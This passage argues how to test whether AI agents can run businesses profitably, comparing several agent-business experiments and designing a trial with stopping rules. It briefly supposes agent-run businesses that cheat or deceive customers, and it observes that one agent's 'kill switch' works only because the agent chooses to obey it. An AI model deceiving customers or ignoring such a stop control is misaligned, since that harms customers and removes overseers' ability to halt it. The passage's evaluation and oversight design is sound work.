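A business's chance of surviving its first year also depends on where and when it opens. First-year survival rates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics range from 71.4% for businesses that opened in the South Atlantic states in 2008 to 84.6% for those that opened in the Pacific states in 2021. If 80% of an agent's businesses survived their first year, the agent could have done better than its human competitors in a bad year or worse in a good one.

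These statistics are a poor match for most agent-run businesses. *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* (Grimoldby, 2026) explains that they cover establishments, which are usually single locations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* counts an establishment's age from the date it first has employees. The statistics therefore leave out the many new businesses that never hire anyone. A website without staff isn't included, and a founder who gives up before hiring doesn't count as a failure.

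Survival also doesn't show whether a business is profitable. An owner may close a profitable shop to retire, while Andon Market could stay open for three years because its backers pay the rent. An agent-run business's survival is informative only if the business pays its own bills.

The best comparison is with people who get the same money, rules and starting date as the agents. *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace built partly on real product listings, explains that losses in a real market can't be undone and conditions can't be held constant from one run to the next, so a later comparison wouldn't do. If the agents trade in December and the people in March, nobody can tell how much of the difference in results comes from the manager's skill and how much from the season.

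A comparison between agents and people depends on whether both get the same budget or the same amount of time. Each of Bottleneck Labs' agents used about $400 of model time in 72 hours. At $30 an hour, that would pay a person for about 13 hours of work, but someone working long days could put in 30 hours over the same period, which would cost $900. An owner deciding whom to hire should compare them at equal total cost. The people should also be allowed to use AI tools, since a human manager in 2026 would normally have them.

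A group of such people might well have finished MMM-Bench with one profitable business or none. At the 4% conversion rate that Faisal gives as typical of human-run businesses, Fable's five businesses would still have lost money overall, even without counting wages. Without a human group for comparison, the fifteen losses aren't evidence that the agents did worse than people.

### How the main experiments compare

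The next table shows how well each of the main experiments meets these requirements. "Partly" under the first requirement means that the agent had to make money, but nobody specified how much would count as success.

| Requirement | Vending-Bench 2 | Anthropic's office shop | Andon Market and café | Bottleneck Labs' seven agents | MMM-Bench | Running Unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim fixed in advance | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
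| Full-cost profit | Model usage given separately | Not shown | No | All but staff time | No, model usage missing | No, model usage missing |
| Log of interventions | None needed | Examples only | Examples only | Full record of agents' actions | Help banned; 21 requests by one model | Requests listed |
| Novelty and insider sales removed | Not applicable | No, nearly all customers were insiders | No | Yes, self-payment excluded | Not reported; all buyers came through ads | No sales by day 15 |
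| Human comparison | Estimate only | None | None | None | Typical conversion rate only | None |
| Number of businesses | Five or six runs per model | One, later with four machines | One of each | Seven, one per model | Fifteen, five per model | One |
| Length | One simulated year | About nine months of published results | Four to five months documented | 72 hours | 77 hours | 60 days planned |
| Errors and harm counted | Partly | Examples only | Examples only | E-mails and invoices counted | Examples only | Errors self-reported |

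No experiment meets every requirement, and none compares its agents with people running the same real business under the same conditions. The experiments with many businesses last only a few days, while those that last for months follow only one or two businesses, which receive a lot of unmeasured help.

*Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by Andon Labs, reports the company's view that the best models could run a vending machine at a profit by late 2025. The company also expects its shop and café to become profitable eventually, because they improve with every new model. The office results support the vending machine claim for friendly customers. The claim about the shop and café is a forecast, which Andon Labs could make testable by naming a date and a monthly profit after all costs.

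### Is the standard too strict?

Many human start-ups would fail this standard. Founders often lose money for years, work without pay and sell first to friends, but people don't conclude from this that humans can't run businesses. Ben Cera made a similar point about Polsia when he said few online stores are profitable.

A single agent-run shop that loses money in its first year doesn't prove anything, so the objection is right about individual businesses. But the standard applies to a general claim about agents. Humans don't need a trial to show that they can run businesses, because millions of them already do. Comparing agents with a group of people under the same conditions also keeps the standard from being too strict. If only 10% of the people make a profit, an agent that makes a profit 10% of the time is doing as well as they are.

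The speed of AI progress is a more serious problem. METR's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so it would grow about eighteenfold during a fifteen-month trial if the trend continued. The models used at the start of the trial would be obsolete by the time the results came out.

However, an owner would also upgrade the agent's model. A trial can allow this if the experimenters set the rule in advance, for example that each agent moves to its developer's newest model within a fixed budget. The result then applies to a regularly updated agent rather than a particular model. If agents succeed with the models of 2027, later ones will probably succeed too, but a failure in 2027 would be weak evidence about what agents can do in 2029.

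A long trial could also harm more people than a short one. That risk is the best reason to start with simulations and rehearsals and to keep the first real businesses small. But agents are already running real businesses with little supervision, and a trial with limits and a public log would probably do less harm per business than those do.

### A trial that could settle the question

A workable experiment would start with online businesses, which need no premises and cost little to repeat. Thirty agents and thirty people would each open one, choosing their own ideas under the same rules. The agents would run on models from three developers, with ten agents per developer. Ten pairs, each made up of one agent and one person, would open their businesses in each of three successive months, so that one unusual week couldn't affect them all. Each business would have three months to set up, and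 its results would count for the next twelve.

Every business would receive $5,000 in working capital and $500 a month for management. An agent would spend the $500 on model usage. At the hourly rate of Bottleneck Labs' agents, that covers about three hours of work a day. Running nonstop would cost about $4,000 a month. A human manager would receive the $500 as pay for about four hours of work a week, minus whatever they spent on AI tools. Any extra hours they worked without pay would be counted as an expense in the business's accounts.

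The sixty businesses would cost at most $750,000, and legal help, monitoring and an independent audit would add $250,000, for a total of at most $1 million. That is a lot for a small research group, but Andon Labs committed $370,000 to one shop, counting the shop's $100,000 budget and three years' rent.

A business would pass if it made a profit over the twelve months after counting all its costs and excluding novelty sales and sales to insiders. Nobody outside the business could make business decisions for it. At least 30 different customers would have to buy from it, so that one lucky order couldn't decide the result. People could sign legal documents and do physical work for the business, at an hourly charge. The experimenters would also give every business, including those run by humans, the same planned tests, such as a duplicate invoice and a customer with a forged document. They would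 refund any money a business lost in these tests.

The trial would need these stopping rules:

- A business closes when it can't pay a bill within 30 days, and nobody gives it more money.
- A monitor halts a business that breaks the law or deceives someone at their expense. The business then counts as a failure.
- If three businesses using the same model cause the same serious harm, all ten using that model pause until the experimenters understand why.
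- Good early results don't end the trial, because experimenters who may stop whenever the figures look favorable will find success too often.

The bank and other account providers should enforce these limits. Tally's "kill switch" is a file named STOP, which Tally says works only because Tally chooses to obey it. Running Unattended describes the prepaid card and restricted access keys as the limits that actually constrain the agent.

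A trial of thirty agent-run businesses could test the claim that more than one in five such businesses would pass. Eleven or more passes would support the claim, since a true rate of 20% or less would produce that many at most 2.6% of the time. Two or fewer would count against it, since a true rate of 20% or more would produce so few at most 4.4% of the time. Three to ten passes would leave the question open. If the true rate were 50%, the trial would have a 95% chance of producing at least eleven passes. These figures again assume independent results, so the trial would need more businesses or more models if results were strongly correlated between businesses using the same model.

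The human group's results help explain why agents fail. If fifteen people passed but only two agents did, the agents would be the problem, whereas if only two of each passed, the more likely cause would be the budget or the market. But with thirty businesses in each group, the trial could reliably detect only gaps of about 35 percentage points or more, so similar pass rates would not prove that agents are as good as people.

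Profit alone would not be enough for a favorable verdict. If eleven businesses made money but six others had to stop because they cheated their customers, the trial would show that agents can earn a profit, but also that an owner shouldn't leave them unsupervised. If thirty businesses ran for fifteen months, or 450 months of operation in total, without a serious error, the upper bound on the risk of one would be about 0.7% a month, or 8% a year.
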